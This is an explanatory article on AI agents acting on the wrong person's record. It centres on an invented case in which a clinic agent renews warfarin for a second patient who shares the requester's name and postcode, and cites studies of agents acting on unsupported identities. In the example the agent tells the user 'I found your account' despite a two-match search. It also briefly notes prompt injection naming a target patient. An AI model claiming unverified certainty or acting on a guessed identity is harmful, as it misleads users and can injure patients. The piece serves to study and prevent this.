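# Hallucinated user identity in AI agents' privileged API calls, with a prescription example

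## How an agent acts on a patient's record

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. It can look up a test result, change an address or send a prescription renewal to a pharmacy. For each of these actions, the agent has to specify whom it concerns. Hallucinated user identity is the error in which an agent treats a person's identity as established without sufficient evidence and identifies the wrong person. In a health-record system, this error can put one person's medicine on another person's record. The system is least likely to block the error when the agent uses a privileged account, meaning one with permission to open every record.

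### From a sentence to a tool call

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a short description of its purpose, and a set of arguments, which are the values a call has to supply. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions are added to the model's prompt as text, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model can then reply with prose for the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.

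Suppose a patient types "What was my last blood sugar result?" into a clinic's chat window. A model with a suitable tool might write this (A1C is a common blood sugar test):

```
{"name": "get_lab_results",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "23", "test": "A1C"}}
```

At this point nothing has happened to any record. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The clinic's application extracts the function name and arguments from the text, runs the database query or web request they describe, and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes either an answer or another call. This repeats until the model stops calling tools, so a longer task may take many calls, with the output of one supplying the arguments of the next.

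The model generates the call's arguments as text, just as it generates prose. The patient wrote "my", and the model put "23" in the call. The call looks the same whether the model copied that number from a line the application placed in the prompt, copied it from an earlier tool result, or made up a plausible one.

Developers can have the provider enforce a tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, so that `patient_id` is always present and always a string. This doesn't ensure that the ID is the right patient's, since "23" and "24" are both valid strings. Microsoft's *Understanding OpenAI functions* also warns that the model "might hallucinate additional arguments".

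### Record numbers and FHIR ids

The application sends its request through an API (application programming interface), which defines the requests a program accepts from other programs and the form each must take. An API works only from what the request contains, whereas a receptionist who hears "it's Anna, about my blood test" can ask for a date of birth or recognise a face. Names don't identify patients reliably, because people share them, change them and spell them in several ways. Record systems therefore give each person a patient identifier, a string that picks out one patient's record, and API calls use it instead of a name.

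Most patients have several identifiers. The one they are likely to have seen is the medical record number (MRN), which appears on hospital letters and wristbands. On its own, an MRN identifies a patient only within the hospital that issued it. Health Intersections' *FHIR Ballot Issue* (2012) describes an older practice in which staff exchanged record numbers alone, and everyone understood from context that they were local. This practice fails once two institutions share records, because 123456 may refer to a different person at each hospital. A complete identifier therefore has two parts, the number and a label for its issuer.

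FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging health records through APIs. It divides a record into units called resources, with one for the patient and one for each laboratory result and prescription. The server that stores a resource gives it its own id. Under the rules of HL7, the standards organisation behind FHIR, that id must be unique among resources of the same type on that server. HL7 gives the example of a patient resource with the id 23 and the identifier 123456. When the record moves to another system, the identifier stays the same, but the id may change.

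The similar names of the two fields, "id" and "identifier", add to the confusion. René Spronk, who was teaching FHIR to beginners, explained in FHIR Chat's *logical id assignment on create* (2019) that introductory courses had switched to a picture of lockers. The id is the number on the locker door, and the identifier belongs to the thing inside.

A request for laboratory results needs the server's id for the patient, but the patient or the doctor usually supplies the record number. The agent therefore has to look up the id first. It searches with `GET /Patient?identifier=123456`, reads the id, 23, from the reply, and then requests the results with `GET /Observation?patient=23&code=A1C`. If it is writing a new order, it puts `Patient/23` in the field that identifies the patient.

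Agents get this wrong in practice. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, set language models to work on clinical tasks on a FHIR test server and had the same models write themselves notes on their failures. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, produced one note entirely about this lookup. The note tells the agent to treat the MRN as a search key, and it lists the usual mistakes:

- putting the raw MRN where the id belongs
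- dropping the leading letter of the MRN and using the remaining digits
- writing a placeholder such as `Patient/UNKNOWN`
- sending the follow-up request before the reply to the lookup has arrived

Moll and colleagues chose this note as an illustration and do not claim it is typical, so it is evidence that these mistakes occur but little evidence of how often.

Most of these wrong ids probably do little harm. No patient has the id UNKNOWN, so the request will normally fail or return nothing. Ids stripped down to their digits are more worrying. If the server numbers its patients in sequence, those digits may well be another patient's id, and the server will then return that patient's record with no sign that it is the wrong one.

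The note's recommended procedure can also fail because it takes the id from the first entry in the search reply. This works on a test server where each MRN belongs to one patient. But on a server that holds records from several hospitals, searching for an MRN without its issuer can match two people, and the first entry may be the wrong one. Moll and colleagues state that these notes are policies for completing a benchmark and should not guide real care.

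NHS England's guide *Identifiers* compares the FHIR id to a database's primary key and distinguishes it from "business" identifiers such as the NHS number, but it allows a system that is the authoritative source for patient records to use the NHS number as the id. Passing the NHS number as the id in every request therefore works on such a server but would be a mistake on most others. HL7 also notes that a system may hold duplicate records for one patient, so even a careful search can return two ids for the right person.

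### The person asking and the person treated

An id determines which record a tool call reaches. Whether that is the right record depends on what the person making the request wanted, so this section distinguishes three roles. The requester is the person whose request the agent is serving. The intended patient is the person the request is about. The target patient is the person whose record the tool call reads or changes.

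FHIR partly makes this separation. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* sets out the standard's format for a medication order, in which the "subject" field records who is to receive the medicine and the "requester" field records who initiated the order. The requester can be the patient, a relative, a clinician, an organisation or a device. HL7 uses "requester" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean the party responsible for activating the order. For a prescription, this will often be the prescriber, even when a relative made the phone call.

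An order must include a subject, but the requester is optional, so an order can be valid without recording who asked for it. The subject is the patient whose id was in the call. If the caller meant someone else, the order will not show it, because the format has no field for the intended patient apart from free-text notes.

When a woman asks her clinic's agent to renew her own blood pressure tablets, she is both the requester and the intended patient. If the call contains her id, she is also the target patient. The agent could safely take that id from her sign-in.

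Now a daughter signs in to her own account and asks for her father's tablets. She is the requester and he is the intended patient. Unlike in the previous example, the sign-in points to the wrong record. If the agent takes the id from it, the agent renews the tablets for the daughter, who becomes the target patient.

A pharmacist who asks on behalf of a customer may have no patient record of their own in the system and may serve hundreds of customers a week, so the sign-in doesn't show which customer the request concerns. The agent has to identify the customer from what the pharmacist typed. If the pharmacist typed a name that two customers share and the agent picks the wrong one, the requester, the intended patient and the target patient are three different people.

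### Sign-in, permission and service accounts

When someone signs in to a website, the server checks the password once and opens a session. It gives the browser a long random string, which the browser attaches to every later request so the server can tell whose request it is without asking for the password again. The language model behind the chat window, however, receives only the text that the application passes to it, which includes the signed-in person's name or number only if a developer arranged for it.

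Checking the password is authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may take a particular action on a particular record. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, complain that people often confuse the two, although software can prove its identity and still have no right to perform the action it requests. They add that a model's choice to call a tool authorizes nothing. The model proposes an action, and another part of the system has to decide whether to allow it.

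Permissions in health care can be quite specific. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* gives the example of a grant to read and search one patient's laboratory results but not that patient's other observations. Such a grant begins with "patient". A grant that begins with "user" covers what a particular signed-in person may see, and one that begins with "system" belongs to the software itself.

Software with system permissions uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Hospitals relied on such accounts long before AI agents, for jobs like copying the day's laboratory results into a billing system overnight. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a standard for connecting software to health records, describes how this works in FHIR. The server's operators approve the program in advance for certain kinds of data, and the program can then obtain a credential to read, for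 example, all the observations within that approval. The standard also allows such a program to use narrower user or patient permissions, but the two sides must then agree separately on how to establish which user or patient applies.

A conventional service account is reasonable for an overnight billing job. Surapani and colleagues observe that such an account runs a stable program against resources fixed beforehand, and programmers can read the code to see which records it will open and why. An agent, however, chooses its tools while it runs and writes the patient's ID into the API call.

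Developers still give agents service accounts, mainly because one credential works for every user and every task. A clinic's agent may talk with dozens of people at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) notes that ordinary access systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived and act for many users simultaneously. With a service account, the developer has only one secret to install. To give the agent a separate credential for each user, the developer has to obtain, store, renew and cancel all of them, and make sure that no conversation ever uses another user's credential.

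Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write in *Back to the Future* that a long-lived API key, a secret string that software presents with each request, is often the fastest way to get an agent working. But it gives broad access, because any person or program that has the key can use the service.

It is also not obvious how to choose a narrower permission. Security practice calls for least privilege, which means granting no more access than the job requires, but a developer may not know in advance what an agent's job will require. In a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to apply least privilege in this situation and how systems should handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a person. One option is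 a delegated token, a credential that lets the agent act for one named person within that person's permissions. However, the OpenID Foundation (2025) still counted delegated authority among the difficult long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

When an agent uses a service account, the record server checks each call against the agent's permissions, which cover every patient. The server therefore accepts a renewal for the father, the daughter, or a stranger who shares the father's name. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out a request that the system should have checked against someone else's permissions.

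## A worked example: a prescription renewed for the wrong patient

In this invented case, a clinic's agent with a service account renews a prescription for the wrong patient. The case shows one way a chat message can lead to this error, but not how likely that is.

Two details of this example come from experiments in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one, agents received search replies that showed one record but gave a count of two. In another, set in a simulated online shop, a second customer had the same name and postcode as the person chatting. One agent told the person "I found your account" and then cancelled an order on the other customer's account.

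### The request and the search

Maria Gonzalez takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has nearly run out. She signs in to her clinic's patient portal, which opens a session under her patient ID, 48213. This ID identifies her record on the clinic's FHIR server. She types, "Please renew my warfarin."

The portal's application looks up pending approvals for patient 48213, finds the note in which her doctor agreed to the renewal, and copies its text into the agent's context: "Renew warfarin 3 mg daily for Maria Gonzalez, 28 tablets, two repeats." It also adds Maria's name and postcode, but not her patient number. The developer built the agent for the clinic's telephone staff, who find callers by name and postcode, and reused it for the portal without changing how it looks up patients.

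The agent therefore has a genuine approval for the right medicine and still has to work out whose record to write it on. Some tests of medical agents skip this step. Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, for example, used questions that already give the patient's number. Here the agent calls a search tool:

```
{"name": "find_patient",
 "arguments": {"name": "Maria Gonzalez", "postcode": "4021"}}
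```

The tool runs a search on the FHIR server. To keep replies short, the developer has set it to return one record at a time. It returns this:

```
{"results": [
   {"id": "48231",
    "name": "Maria Gonzalez",
    "postcode": "4021"}],
 "total_matches": 2}
```

The `results` field lists the records returned, here only one, and `id` is the value that later calls need. Any record the search returned would have the same name and postcode, because those were the search terms, so they don't confirm that this is the right patient. The last field, `total_matches`, counts every matching record, including those not listed. Two women called Maria Gonzalez live at this postcode, and the reply lists only the one who isn't signed in.

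FHIR servers can report such a count themselves. HL7's *search set bundle* defines an optional `total` field for the number of matches, and Oracle's *Limit Size Parameter* explains that limiting the number of records returned does not change it. A limit of one is low for a real tool, though. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, Zhao and colleagues found that even among deployed tools that silently truncate their results, nearly all return at least ten records, which would have been enough to list both women.

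The count of two shows that Maria's name and postcode match more than one record. The agent could fetch the second record or ask Maria for her date of birth. Instead it writes "I found your account, Maria" and continues with 48231. Maria has no reason to object, because the message includes no detail she could recognise as wrong, such as another woman's street.

Whether an agent would do this depends partly on the model. Given a count like this one, most of the older models that Zhao and colleagues tested usually acted on the record in view, while the newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record and then did not act. Maria's clinic runs an older model. A newer one would offer less protection if the tool returned the first match with no count, because the newest models also changed the wrong customer's account in the shop test, where the lookup result did not indicate that there was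 a second customer.

The two ids differ only in the order of their last two digits, which makes the mistake hard to spot in a log. The agent copied 48231 correctly from the search reply, so the mistake did not come from garbling a number.

### The order

The agent now writes the prescription as a FHIR MedicationRequest, and the application sends it to the server:

```
POST /MedicationRequest

{"resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
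 "status": "active",
 "intent": "order",
 "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Warfarin 3 mg tablets"},
 "subject": {"reference": "Patient/48231"},
 "authoredOn": "2026-12-01",
 "requester": {"reference": "Practitioner/112"},
 "dosageInstruction": [{"text": "Take one tablet daily"}],
 "dispenseRequest": {
   "quantity": {"value": 28, "unit": "tablet"},
   "numberOfRepeatsAllowed": 2}}
```

`POST` is the web command for creating something new. The fields have these meanings:

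| Field | Meaning in this order |
| --- | --- |
| `resourceType` | The kind of record to create, a medication order |
| `status` | The order is in force; a `draft` would not be |
| `intent` | This is an actual order, as opposed to a proposal or a plan |
| `medicationCodeableConcept` | The medicine, given here as plain text |
| `subject` | The patient who is to receive the medicine |
| `authoredOn` | The date of the order |
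| `requester` | The doctor responsible for it |
| `dosageInstruction` | How to take the tablets |
| `dispenseRequest` | How much to supply: 28 tablets, then two repeats, so 84 in all |

Of these, HL7 requires the status, intent, medication and subject, along with the resource type that every FHIR record carries. Real agents write orders in this format. In the experiments by Moll and colleagues, one of the notes the models wrote contains a template for ordering naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with the same required fields and a date.

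Maria's order matches the doctor's note in everything except the patient. The drug and dose are right, and the doctor did approve them for a woman called Maria Gonzalez. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats choosing the right tool but the wrong real-world person or object as a distinct kind of error, because a test that checks only the tool and the form of its arguments would mark the call correct.

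Filling in FHIR's optional `priorPrescription` field, which links a new order to the one it replaces, might have exposed the mistake. The agent would have had to look for an existing warfarin order on record 48231 and would have found none, which is odd for a renewal. But the agent left the field out, and the server accepts orders without it.

### What the server checks

The application sends the order with the credential of the agent's service account. HL7 leaves authentication and authorization out of its rules for the FHIR API and refers developers to separate security guidance, so servers differ in the details. The clinic's server makes four checks:

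1. **The credential is valid.** The clinic's IT staff issued it to the agent, and it has not expired. Pass.
2. **The credential permits the action.** The account may create medication orders for any patient at the clinic. Pass.
3. **The patient exists.** There is a record at `Patient/48231`. Pass.
4. **The request is well formed.** It has every required field, and each value is of an allowed kind. Pass.

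The order passes the fourth check, so the server returns `201 Created` with the new order's id. If the check had failed, the server would have returned error code 400, or 422 if the order broke one of the clinic's own rules. The agent takes the `201` response as success and tells Maria that her warfarin is on its way to the pharmacy.

Nothing has checked whether 48231 is the number of the person who signed in. The server could not check this from the request, which contains the service account's credential and the number 48231. The signed-in person's number, 48213, is in the portal's session. The portal's application has both numbers when it sends the order and could have compared them, but the clinic's developer never wrote that check.

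FHIR has a rule for searches that match too many records, but it did not apply to the agent's order. In a conditional update, a program updates a record by sending search terms instead of an id, and the server finds the match. If several records match, HL7 tells the server to refuse with the error code 412, meaning that the terms were not selective enough. Maria's agent searched in one request and wrote in another, so the order reached the server with a definite id and no sign that the id came from a search with two matches.

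A clinic's own rules may also check for medical problems, such as a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes or a second order for the same drug. These rules compare the order with the record it names. Maria's record already lists warfarin, so a duplicate check might well have stopped an order there until someone confirmed that it was a renewal. Record 48231 lists no warfarin, so the same check would not flag the order on the wrong patient's record.

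### A number that matches no record

Suppose the agent had skipped the search and made up an id, say 90000, which belongs to nobody at the clinic. The first two checks would still pass, but the third would fail. Google Cloud's *FHIR referential integrity* describes this protection in Google's own record store, where a write fails if it refers to a nonexistent record. Medblocks' tutorial *Referencing Other Resources* has learners trigger the error on purpose by submitting a blood test for a patient who isn't on the server. The reply includes "Resource Patient/123 not found".

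With such a message, the agent can search again, or tell Maria that the renewal failed and she should phone the clinic. Her tablets may come a day later, but no order exists and nobody is harmed. But if the agent had happened to invent 48231, the server would have accepted it, just as it accepted the copied one.

Even the check for nonexistent patients has gaps. Operators can switch it off in Google Cloud's store. HAPI FHIR, another FHIR server, also describes it as configurable, as does Oracle's *Validating references and referential integrity*. According to Google Cloud, the check does not cover references that give only a business identifier, such as a medical record number, or only a human-readable name. An agent that filled in the subject as "Maria Gonzalez", with no id, could get past this check. The order would then be attached to no record, and someone at the clinic or pharmacy would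 probably have to sort it out by hand.

### At the pharmacy

The order for 48231 has no such defect. The clinic's system sends it to a local pharmacy with the name, date of birth and address on record 48231. The pharmacist counts out 28 tablets and prints a label with the name Maria Gonzalez. The label matches the order, which matches the record. The pharmacy then texts the phone number on that record, and the second Maria Gonzalez comes to collect the tablets.

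The assistant at the counter asks for her name, which matches the label, and hands over the bag. Asking for her date of birth or her street would have made no difference, since the pharmacy received those details from her record too. If the first Maria, whom the doctor meant to treat, had arrived before her namesake, a check by name alone might have given her the tablets by luck, but a check of her date of birth would have turned her away.

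People could still have stopped the error here. The pharmacist might have noticed that this customer had never had warfarin before and phoned the clinic. But a receptionist who only opened record 48231 would have seen an active order in a doctor's name and confirmed it. The mix-up would probably have been found only if someone had asked the doctor about the order or asked the customer why she takes the drug. In this case nobody calls, and the second Maria, who had a blood test at the clinic the week before, assumes her doctor has started her on something new.

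She goes home with warfarin, a blood thinner that no doctor chose for her and that could make her bleed. The pharmacy may supply it twice more. Her record now lists warfarin as a current medicine, and the next clinician to open it has no obvious reason to doubt the entry. FHIR has a status for withdrawing such an order, `entered-in-error`, but someone has to discover the mistake before using it.

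The first Maria has no new tablets, although the agent has told her they are coming, and she will soon run out of the drug that protects her from clots. Her record, 48213, still shows the old prescription, now used up, and no renewal. If she phones, the receptionist will find no order to trace. The server's log shows that the agent's service account created a valid order for patient 48231. To connect that order with her request, someone would have to find her chat in the portal's logs and notice that the last two digits of her patient number were swapped.

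## What counts as hallucinating someone's identity

An agent hallucinates an identity when it is wrong about who the requester or patient is and treats the matter as settled without evidence that settles it. Maria's agent told her "I found your account" when it had found only an account with her name on it. In one ordinary sense the agent made nothing up, since it correctly copied a real patient's number into a valid order.

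### Evidence about one particular person

An agent treats an identity as settled when it acts on it or states it as fact, such as by writing `Patient/48231` into an order, but not when it asks "What is your date of birth?" Anyone with a log of the conversation and the tool calls can judge this without knowing what went on inside the model. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) scores agents this way. For most of the 656 cases in its benchmark, software replays the run and checks what the agent had seen before it acted, without inspecting the model's hidden reasoning.

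Lin and colleagues also require the evidence to be about the specific thing the agent is acting on. Suppose an agent is about to refund charge C2 but has read only that another charge, C1, was for $49.99. It has not established the amount of C2, even if C2 was also for $49.99. In Maria's case, the doctor's note established that a woman called Maria Gonzalez should have warfarin. Only a name and postcode linked that woman to record 48231, and the search reply showed that two patients shared that name and postcode.

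Zhao and colleagues define a claim as settled when it is true in every situation that could have produced what the agent has observed. If σ is the set of those situations and φ is the set of situations in which the claim is true, then the claim is settled when σ ⊆ φ. It is refuted if it is true in none of the situations in σ, and open otherwise. After the search, the woman in the chat could have been patient 48231 or the patient whose record the reply left out. The claim "48231 is her record" was true in the first situation and false in the second, so it was open. The count of two also refuted the assumption that only one patient fitted the search terms.

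Under this standard, an agent may still act on an open claim if it asks the user and the answer settles the claim, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Maria's agent could have written the order and immediately said that a second patient matched, provided someone could cancel the order before the pharmacy filled it.

Taken literally, this standard is very hard to meet, because evidence about a person almost never rules out every alternative. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, by Rahul Suresh Babu and Shashank Indukuri, gives a graded rule instead. Each candidate record gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. The agent may act only if the best score exceeds a threshold τ and beats the second-best score by more than a margin δ. Two women with the same name and postcode would score the same, so the margin would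 be zero and the agent would have to ask. This rule looks more workable than requiring certainty, but someone has to choose τ and δ, and the paper gives little guidance on how. Its tests prompted the models to compare candidates and used no calibrated scores.

### Four forms, and what a server can reject

The error takes four forms, which differ in how much protection a record server gives without help from other software.

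| Form | Example at Maria's clinic | Can the server reject it unaided? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented identifier | The agent makes up 90000 | Usually, if no patient has that number |
| Altered identifier | The portal supplies 48213 and the agent writes 48231 | Only if no patient has the altered number |
| Another person's identifier | The agent copies 48231 from a search reply | No |
| Unfounded belief about who is speaking | The agent takes a daughter for her father | No |

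How often an invented ID matches a real patient depends on how the server assigns IDs. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers that don't start with zero. If a clinic has given 30,000 of them to patients, one picked at random will belong to a patient one time in three. If the IDs are long random strings, an invented one will almost never match.

An altered number is more likely to belong to another patient on a server that numbers patients in sequence, because a small change tends to land in the same block, where nearly every number is in use. Hogkinson also points out, in *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, that people can easily spot a misspelled name in an email but not one changed character in a user ID. "Steven" and "Stephen" may refer to the same man in a letter but to different accounts in a computer system. Some identifiers include a check digit, which software calculates from the other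 digits to catch most errors of this kind, but FHIR doesn't require one in a server's ids.

As with Maria's order, the server has nothing to object to when the agent supplies another patient's number, however the agent came by it.

An agent's unfounded belief about who is speaking may not show up in its request. Suppose a daughter signs in to her own account and asks about her father's blood test, and the agent mistakes her for him. It uses the right patient id but reads out results that he has not agreed to share with her. A server that receives only the service account's credential can't detect this mistake about the requester. Maria's agent made both kinds of mistake, because it used another woman's number and also told the person in the chat that the record was hers.

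### The right tool and the wrong person

Suresh Babu and Indukuri separate two things that tests of agents often run together. They write an action as

a = ⟨t, B̂, x⟩

where t is the tool, B̂ is the set of people or things the agent has chosen as targets, and x is everything else in the call, such as a dose. Let t\* be the correct tool. For an action with one target, let ê be the target the agent chose and e\* the one the user intended. Tool correctness is 1 if t = t\* and 0 otherwise. Entity correctness is 1 if ê = e\* and 0 otherwise. An entity binding failure is an action with t = t\* and ê ≠ e\*. There are four possible outcomes:

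| Tool correct? | Entity correct? | Outcome | Maria's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Wrong tool and wrong entity | The agent cancels a prescription on record 48231 |
| No | Yes | Wrong tool | The agent cancels a prescription on record 48213 |
| Yes | No | Entity binding failure | The agent renews warfarin on record 48231 |
| Yes | Yes | Successful grounded action | The agent renews warfarin on record 48213 |

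Maria's case belongs in the row for entity binding failures. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment, the models never chose the wrong tool but often acted on the wrong target.

Many actions have several targets, and such an action fails if any of them is wrong. A prescription, for example, names a patient and a prescriber. Maria's order named the right doctor, Practitioner/112, but the wrong patient.

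The table compares what the agent did with what the user intended. It leaves out what the agent had reason to believe, so the table alone isn't enough to distinguish a hallucination from an honest mistake based on bad information. "Misbinding" is a useful word for attaching a correct action or correct data to the wrong real person, whether or not a hallucination caused it.

### Other ways to reach the wrong person

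If an impostor signs in with Maria's stolen password, the agent has good evidence for a false conclusion. The clinic has a security problem, but the agent hasn't hallucinated. The agent does hallucinate if a stranger types "I'm Maria Gonzalez" and it takes this as proof. A typed name can show which patient the user means, but it can't establish who the user is. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) found that language models can come to treat an unverified claim of identity as verified, although in its tests this did not change what the models were permitted to do.

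An attacker may also plant instructions in a document that the agent reads, naming the patient whose record it should change. The agent then changes the wrong patient's record because it obeys the attacker, not because it is mistaken about who anyone is. This is still a serious weakness in an agent with access to every record.

Sometimes the error is in the records. If the clinic has two records for the same Maria, either id leads to the right woman, but each record holds only part of her history. A clinician who opens the one without her latest blood test may misjudge her dose. If staff have mistakenly merged two women's records, one id leads to both histories. The agent can then use the right id and still put warfarin on a list that the other woman's doctor will read, and choosing the id more carefully would not prevent this.

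A session can also identify the wrong person. Suppose Maria signs in on a tablet in the waiting room and walks away, and the next patient sits down and types, "Please renew my thyroid tablets." The session gives the agent Maria's number, and it is normally reasonable for the agent to rely on it. However, if the agent has read Maria's record and it lists no thyroid medicine, the agent has a reason to stop and ask. If it carries on, it comes much closer to hallucinating, because it has evidence against the identity it is using.

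### A second match that the search hides

Suppose Maria's clinic had a search tool that returned only record 48231, with no count of matches, when two patients matched. Nothing in the reply would suggest to the agent that there was a second patient. Did the agent hallucinate, or was the tool's output misleading?

According to Zhao and colleagues, an agent that acts without asking after using a tool that returns only the first match has assumed more than its evidence supports. The tool gives the same kind of reply whether one patient fits or two, so the reply doesn't show that only one does. But they are lenient about blaming the agent, because in their experiments the description of this tool read like that of a tool that lists every match, and an agent that trusted the description could not have told the two tools apart. They write that acting in that situation "tests the interface more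 than the agent".

They also prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, any agent is equally likely to act before asking its first question in both cases. A more careful model can ask more often, but it can't limit the extra questions to cases where a second patient exists. The graded rule has a similar weakness, because the margin δ can't be applied without a second score, and there is none when the tool returns a single candidate.

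Most of the fault lies with the tool if it is described as returning a full list. The agent is more at fault if it had some warning that the list might be incomplete, and where the warning appears affects how agents behave. When a note in the search result said that other records might also match, the newest Claude and GPT models acted in 3% to 14% of runs. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, they acted in 38% to 81%. Older models mostly acted either way. An agent that had read such a note and still wrote to the wrong record would be hallucinating under the definition above, and so, less blatantly, would one that ignored the limit in its tool description.

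Maria's case is complicated because people share names, and relatives with the same name may well share a postcode. An agent about to order a blood thinner arguably has reason to ask for a date of birth even when a search returns one record and indicates that there are no others.

### A guess that turns out right

Now suppose the search had listed Maria's own record first, again with a count of two. The agent ignores the count and writes the order to 48213, and Maria gets her tablets. The agent has behaved exactly as it did before, and the order is correct only because the database happened to list Maria first. Zhao and colleagues found the same dependence on list order in their simulated shop. When the tool returned only the first match and the person chatting was listed before the other customer, the agents never changed the wrong account.

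This is an unsupported action, which Lin and colleagues count as a failure, but it isn't an identity hallucination, because the identity is right. In their single-action tasks, when agents acted, they did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the software around it. Those tasks cover many kinds of evidence besides identity, so the figures don't measure how often agents guess a patient's identity. They suggest, though, that agents act early often enough for lucky guesses to matter.

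Suresh Babu and Indukuri similarly treat any action on a particular target as unsafe when the instruction and the records do not single out one target, as when a request fits several people. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparable rule from American agency law, under which a human agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

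A clinic that counts only wrong orders will miss the times an agent guessed a patient's identity and happened to be right. It may conclude that the agent is safe when its guesses have been right only because patients have had distinctive names so far. Someone studying harm to patients can reasonably leave correct guesses out.

### A wrong date of birth from the requester

Maria may also give wrong information. Suppose the agent asks for her date of birth and she mistypes the year. If no patient matches, the search fails and the agent can ask again. But if the mistyped date is the other Maria Gonzalez's date of birth, the agent finds a single record that matches the name, postcode and date. The order is a misbinding, but it would be unfair to call it a hallucination by the agent, because the error began with Maria and the agent asked a sensible question and followed her answer.

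The agent would share the blame if it had evidence against her answer and used the typed date without asking. If the application had given it the signed-in patient's number, for example, the typed date would have pointed to one record and the session to another. Since the application withheld that number, some of the blame would fall on its developer.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test of whether an agent would notice such a conflict, in which users made false claims. In one task, a user asks the agent to deactivate an employee's account and says that she is not assigned to any project, but her record shows one assignment. In tasks like this, older models acted in 67% of runs when the user made no such claim and in 28% when the user did, so the false claim made them more careful. But when users said that only one record fitted, and the search found two, the rate of acting rose from 65%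 to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that older models check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust claims about any other record. If that is right, such a model would probably notice a date of birth that disagreed with the record in front of it, but would be much less likely to look for a second patient whom the requester had, in effect, told it to ignore.

### The dispute over the word

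Some people would not call Maria's case a hallucination. Hogkinson, a security researcher at Cisco, uses the word only for things that do not exist, such as a made-up web address or user. When a model replaces one valid identifier with another, Hogkinson calls it "AI identity corruption". Suresh Babu and Indukuri, as their title suggests, write about binding failures. On this view, 48231 is a real identifier that the agent copied correctly, and the error was attaching it to the wrong woman.

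The narrower usage is practical because an organisation needs different defences against made-up users and real but wrong ones. A call for a made-up user returns an error that someone will see, whereas calls for the wrong user are logged as successes. Hogkinson gives no measurements, and the article recommends a kind of workflow software that its publisher, Splunk, sells. The distinction is still sound, and the table of four forms depends on it.

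The case for the wider usage is that the agent asserted something its evidence did not support. It told Maria it had found her account, but it had made up the connection between her and a real number. The narrow usage also makes the name of an error depend on chance. If an agent makes up a five-digit number, the error is a hallucination when nobody has that number, but the same behaviour becomes identity corruption when one patient in the city happens to have it. A definition based on evidence avoids this, but classifying a case then requires the agent's log, because the server's records alone don't show what the agent had seen.

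The wider usage can also mislead because many people who hear "hallucination" assume that the details are fictional and no real person is involved. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters story from November 2026, shows why that assumption matters. One Meta employee used Muse, a consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026, for fishing weather and tides. One day it added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account or discussed banking with it, and he feared that he was seeing another customer's money. Other employees reported messages about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered.

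Meta's spokesman said many of the messages staff had flagged as possible account mix-ups were hallucinations, and that the company had already dealt with them. In late September, a member of the Muse team had given much the same explanation for a user's report of a similar problem, calling it a temporary glitch that the company resolved the same day. The post about the bank balances came in November. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was making up the information or passing on other people's.

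The employee could not have told from the message whether Muse invented the balances or took them from another customer's account, since a made-up balance can be as exact as a real one. Muse had no grounds for calling them his in either case. But if Muse invented them, the harm was mostly confusion, and if they came from another customer's account, Meta had exposed that person's finances to a stranger. Someone at Meta with access to the agent's logs could check where the figures came from.

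## How a language model comes to write the wrong identifier

A language model can write the wrong patient number by matching a number to the wrong name, miscopying a number, making one up for a required field, or reusing one from an earlier patient. Researchers have studied all four faults, but mostly in tests without patients and often without an agent, so the evidence linking them to real identity errors is stronger for some than for others.

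### Connecting a name with a number

Suppose the text that an agent's model is working from includes this list:

```
Ann   50117
Joe   50342
Pete  50468
Tim   50923
```

To answer "What is Joe's number?", the model must connect 50342 with Joe and not with Ann. Researchers call this binding. The training data did not include this list, so the model has to form the connection as it processes the text.

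Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked out one way that models do this. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of numbers for each one, called its activations. In Feng and Steinhardt's main test, the prompt placed one person in the capital of France, say, and another in the capital of Thailand, and LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, had to name each person's city. They proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to both halves of a pair:

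- name: Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- country: Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the name, a is the country, and k is the label, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The f terms encode the name or country, and the b terms encode the label. When a question mentions the second person, the model looks up the country with label 1.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels inside the model and left the names and countries alone:

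| Labels swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

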